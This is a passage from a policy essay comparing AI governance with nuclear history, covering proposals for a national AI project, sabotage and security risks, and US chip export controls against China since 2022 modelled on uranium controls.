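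Foreign governments might cooperate, and the United States could offer money, military protection or access to its market in return, but their own phone makers, carmakers and AI companies would be asking for the same parts. Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan, the emergency most likely to bring about a national project, could also cut off the project's supply of chips.

### Unnecessary, or dangerous?

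The simplest objection is that companies are already doing the job. Several are trying different approaches, much as Groves paid for several ways of separating uranium, and a merger could end some of that variety. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, argues that the government should instead get AI companies to spend at least 75% of their compute on serving businesses, researchers and the public. It calls curing cancer by the end of Trump's term "very doable", partly because developers have committed $2.4 billion of compute to the Genesis Mission. This assumes that computing is the main bottleneck in cancer research, but new treatments also need biological discoveries and long clinical trials.

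Supporters of a national project answer that companies cannot provide security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but the threat is plausible, and intelligence agencies could help counter it. However, the Army ran the Manhattan Project, and Soviet spies still obtained the implosion design. Strict vetting could also exclude Chinese citizens, who include many of the best AI researchers in the United States. That could repeat the mistake of 1940, when the uranium committee shut out Fermi and Szilard.

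*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a national project would invite sabotage. China would be in danger if the United States lost control of a superintelligence and at America's mercy if it didn't, so it would have reason to disrupt the project with spies and cyberattacks or, as a last resort, to bomb its data centres. Satellites could easily find such a large site, and building it underground would take three to five times as long as building it above ground.

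Private data centres are just as exposed to attack, so this is partly an argument against anybody racing to superintelligence. An openly military project would probably alarm China more than a private one. But bombing a data centre on American soil would risk war between nuclear powers, and Chinese leaders would have to be confident they knew which training run to stop. Hendrycks and his colleagues may therefore be right to expect cyberattacks but too quick to expect anything worse.

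Aschenbrenner also argues that elected governments, not chief executives, should control AI this powerful. Gibbons notes that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, according to polls. Moving AI into government would not spread power more widely unless Congress also wrote rules for who could use it.

A merger might at least make it easier to slow down. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", but a company that pauses alone may be overtaken by a rival. Aschenbrenner argues that a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. The commission's version would have less freedom to do so, because Congress would have set it up to race.

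## Is an AI chip like enriched uranium, and does controlling it control AI?

A government that can't get more chips for itself may still be able to keep them from a rival. The United States has tried to do this to China since October 2022, and several researchers want a worldwide system of chip controls modelled on nuclear controls. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium."

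The plan is aimed mainly at terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need a licence identifying the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The hope is that China would do the same, because neither China nor the United States gains if a terrorist group gets hold of dangerous technology. Russia accepted American help in securing its enriched uranium after the Soviet collapse for much the same reason.

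Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes controlling each country's access to chips. His model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars members from exporting nuclear material to states that don't comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import large numbers of the best chips only if an agency like the IAEA had approved its regulation of advanced AI. The agreement would need few members at first, because the companies that dominate chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

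### Uranium or centrifuge?

Sastry and colleagues compare making chips with mining and processing uranium ore, and training a model with enriching the uranium. They admit in a footnote that this isn't quite right. A chip processes data, so it is more like a centrifuge than like the uranium inside one, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

The difference matters for inspectors. A bomb uses up its uranium, so an inspector who can account for all of a country's uranium knows roughly how many bombs it could make. A chip, like a centrifuge, can be used again and again, so a thousand smuggled chips can train one model after another until they wear out.

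| Property | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | 6 to 59 makers of each controlled dual-use product | One company for some steps |
| Detection | Radioactive, but centrifuge plants are easy to hide | Easy to smuggle, but large data centres are visible from space |
| Measurement | Weight and concentration, which suggest the purpose | Number and speed, which don't |
| Substitutes | Plutonium | Older chips, rented chips, better methods |
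| Civilian demand | Mostly reactor fuel | Businesses and consumers of all kinds |
| Payoff | None without enough for a bomb | Rises gradually with quantity |
| Loss of value | Negligible | Large within a few years |
| Copying the product | Impossible | Almost free |

Concentrated production is the best argument for controlling chips. The count of 6 to 59 makers makes this argument look slightly stronger than it is, because that count covers industrial goods that also have nuclear uses, while the chip figure covers the hardest steps in the process. But no country, including the United States, can currently make a leading AI chip without foreign suppliers.

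Unlike uranium, chips can also help enforce the rules. Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest firmware that helps verify a chip's location. A trusted computer sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be less than 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a chip in Shenzhen could not pass for one in Singapore. A chip that failed the test, or whose licence had expired, could shut itself down. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, and Hendrycks and his colleagues don't claim that it is perfectly secure.

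It is much harder to tell what people are doing with AI chips than with enriched uranium. Uranium enriched to 4% is suitable for a power station, while enrichment to 90% suggests a weapons programme. A data centre training a model for drug research looks much like one training a model for cyberattacks, and one model may be able to do both.

Belfield argues that chip controls would not affect most of the electronics industry. He cites a 2024 estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Those shares are based on the number of chips, and AI chips are unusually large. By 2025 the four biggest designers were using about 12% of advanced logic production, so the controls now cover a much bigger business than those shares suggest.

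Unlike enriched uranium, a trained model can be copied. A thief who steals a bomb design still needs uranium, but one who steals a trained model has the finished product, and running it takes far less compute than training it did. DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model, which fit on a portable hard drive, so anyone can download them and avoid the training run. Sastry and colleagues call public release a significant threat to chip controls, and export officers cannot stop it.

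### Controlling ore and centrifuges

Governments first tried to control uranium by buying it. In 1942, American officials began negotiating secret deals with the Belgian Congo, Brazil, India and others. By the end of the war, according to Ord, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore.

This probably slowed the Soviet programme until the Soviets captured German uranium and developed their own mines. Low-grade uranium ore is too common for anyone to control for long.

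Later controls relied more on inspections and restrictions on equipment, and they had large gaps. In 1991 and 1992 inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of what it needed for a nuclear weapons programme from Western companies. The Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* describes how this led the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main club of exporting countries, to restrict dual-use goods as well. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* notes that materials and technology bought abroad for peaceful purposes were prominent in the known cases of proliferation, and counts all of those cases as failures of export control. However, a list of known cases will make the controls look bad, because it leaves out any country that gave up early when it couldn't get a part.

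*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that even well-enforced controls would not stop a country from enriching uranium. Kemp concluded from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps as little as $20 million, compared with $512 million in 1940s dollars for K-25.

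Accounts of Kemp's findings give slightly different numbers. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, says that 13 of the 20 states with enrichment plants built them without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) says that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. On either count, most of the states did not depend on imports that export controls could have stopped. Some, such as Italy and Sweden, were already industrial countries, so their success is weaker evidence of what a poor country could do.

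Kemp accepts that controls make the job harder and can keep a state from building high-performance machines, as Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, points out. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp added that controls can make things worse for governments that are bad at running research programmes, naming Libya and possibly Iraq as examples.

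In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery gives export controls more credit, but treats them as one obstacle among several. His main case is Abdul Qadeer Khan, who stole European centrifuge plans for Pakistan and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete, and the machine was a difficult design that its European developers had already abandoned. Pakistan's version took six years, while countries that developed a simpler centrifuge on their own took two years on average. Khan's customers also had to buy recognisable parts abroad, so intelligence agencies could track their purchases. In 2003 the agencies followed a shipment from the factory and intercepted it on its way to Libya.

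These findings conflict less than they seem to, because controls did little against a country that built its own simple machine but slowed and exposed countries that tried to buy a better one.

Sastry and colleagues say nuclear controls helped keep the number of countries with the bomb small. Kemp's evidence suggests the main reason was restraint, since most countries that could enrich uranium for a weapon chose not to build one. They had allies or trade to lose, or no enemy that seemed to justify it. No such restraint applies to AI, which companies want to build because customers pay for it.

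Kemp's argument also depends on the required technology staying the same. A country that wants a bomb today can use a centrifuge from the 1960s, and its engineers have had half a century to catch up, whereas a country that wants the best AI has to match chips that improve every year. Belfield therefore thinks that chip controls can work even though nuclear suppliers struggled with theirs, because a buyer can't stockpile enough chips to stay competitive. This is persuasive for a race between leading countries, but much less so for terrorists, who don't need the best model. An old chip still runs as fast as it did when it was new, and better methods keep increasing what it can do.

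### American chip controls since 2022

The first American rule, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted a chip only if it exceeded both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scored about 15,800 (989 × 16). The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia continued selling to China with the H800, a version of the H100 whose links were slowed to 400 gigabytes per second.

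In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test, which stopped sales of the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed but plenty of fast memory. This made it good for running models rather than training them. The 2022 rule had also restricted the machines needed to make advanced chips, and in December 2024 Washington extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

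Policy has been less consistent since then. President Biden's last rule would have limited chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department issued rules in January 2026 that limited the quantity of these sales and excluded Nvidia's newest chips. Meanwhile, the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the chips the US had just approved.

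Controls on AI chips are closer to a trade policy in which security is one of several aims than to the way governments treat enriched uranium. Their effect is hard to measure because they have rarely stayed the same for more than a year.

### Smuggling and Chinese production

In 2024 Belfield wrote that most assessments found smuggling to be insignificant. That now looks too optimistic. In June 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, enough for 68 clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled chips, and those that arrive may be scattered among many buyers. But the trade is clearly large. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network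 that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

Chinese companies have also been able to rent chips legally in other countries, and they can bring the models they train on them into China. Enrichment plants serve foreign customers too, but a plant's operator knows how far it has enriched the uranium and can refuse to go further. A company renting out chips usually can't see what its customer is training.

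China's own production is growing but remains small. Its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, because the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. SMIC uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei had obtained many of its logic chips from TSMC through another company's orders, so its earlier output overstated what China could make by itself. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies were only beginning to produce.

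In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2025 chip output would provide about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's, and he expected the share to fall. He favours strict controls, so his estimate may be low, but even a much higher one would leave a huge gap. China may eventually get around chip controls by developing its own technology, much as Soviet miners broke the uranium ore monopoly by finding other supplies. Reuters reported the same month that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machine, although it had not yet produced a working chip.

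China can restrict supplies too. It banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington restricted HBM exports, and suspended the ban a year later. Akimitsu finds that, for every mineral with reported reserves, deposits are spread among more countries than refineries are. A country that controls refining therefore has an advantage only until others build refineries. The same is true of uranium mills and chip factories, though chip factories take others much longer to build.

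### Do the controls help Huawei?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and that the rules had pushed Chinese companies to support domestic suppliers. He argued the United States would do better if Chinese developers kept building on American chips. Sastry and colleagues, who generally favour controlling compute, also warn that export controls encourage other countries to build supply chains without American parts.

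Nvidia had sales to lose, but the argument has some merit. A Chinese company that can buy the best American chips has less reason to settle for Huawei's. Defenders of the controls answer that China was already spending heavily on chip independence years before 2022 and would have continued whatever Washington did. They also think that shortages of equipment and memory limit Huawei more than a lack of customers does. If so, selling American chips to China would add to its compute without reducing Huawei's output much.

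The shortage of AI chips weakens Huang's case further. When memory and packaging limit production, Nvidia could sell the accelerators bound for China to other customers, so losing Chinese customers does not necessarily reduce its sales.

### How much time do the controls buy?

Sastry and colleagues expect compute controls to affect when a country or group gets a capability rather than whether it does. The growth rates estimated for compute and methods give a rough idea of the delay:

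delay in years = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*)

Here *k* is how many times more compute the leader has, and *g* is the follower's yearly growth in compute multiplied by its yearly gain from better methods. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of its American rival's compute. If its compute grows 4.5-fold and its methods improve threefold each year, *g* is 13.5, and it reaches its rival's present level in about 11 months. If the controls stop its compute from growing at all, only its methods improve, and reaching that level takes 25 months, by which time the rival will be much further ahead.

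The real delay could be longer, because many better methods work well only in large models, or shorter, because followers can train on the output of the leader's models. Hendrycks and his colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between training compute and benchmark scores as a reason to expect controls to work. But this correlation can't show how much a follower with less compute would gain from newer methods.

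Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because without them Chinese companies might still have been behind, since they had less money, or might have taken the lead. The best evidence that the controls mattered comes from developers at DeepSeek and Alibaba, who have described being short of chips.

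Controls may also help a government limit how many AI systems a rival can use for office work, cyberattacks or research, a benefit that model rankings don't measure. A country with few chips may have a model nearly as good as the best, or even the same one, but it can't run as many copies.

Controlling chips would do much less against a small group that needs only a few copies of a model. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10,000 chips to train today, and methods improve threefold a year. The same run would need about 1,100 chips in two years and 120 in four, and somebody might release the finished model sooner. It is feasible to track 10,000 chips in one building, but tracking every group of 120 would mean inspecting many ordinary businesses, and many of the chips would have been sold before anyone started a register.
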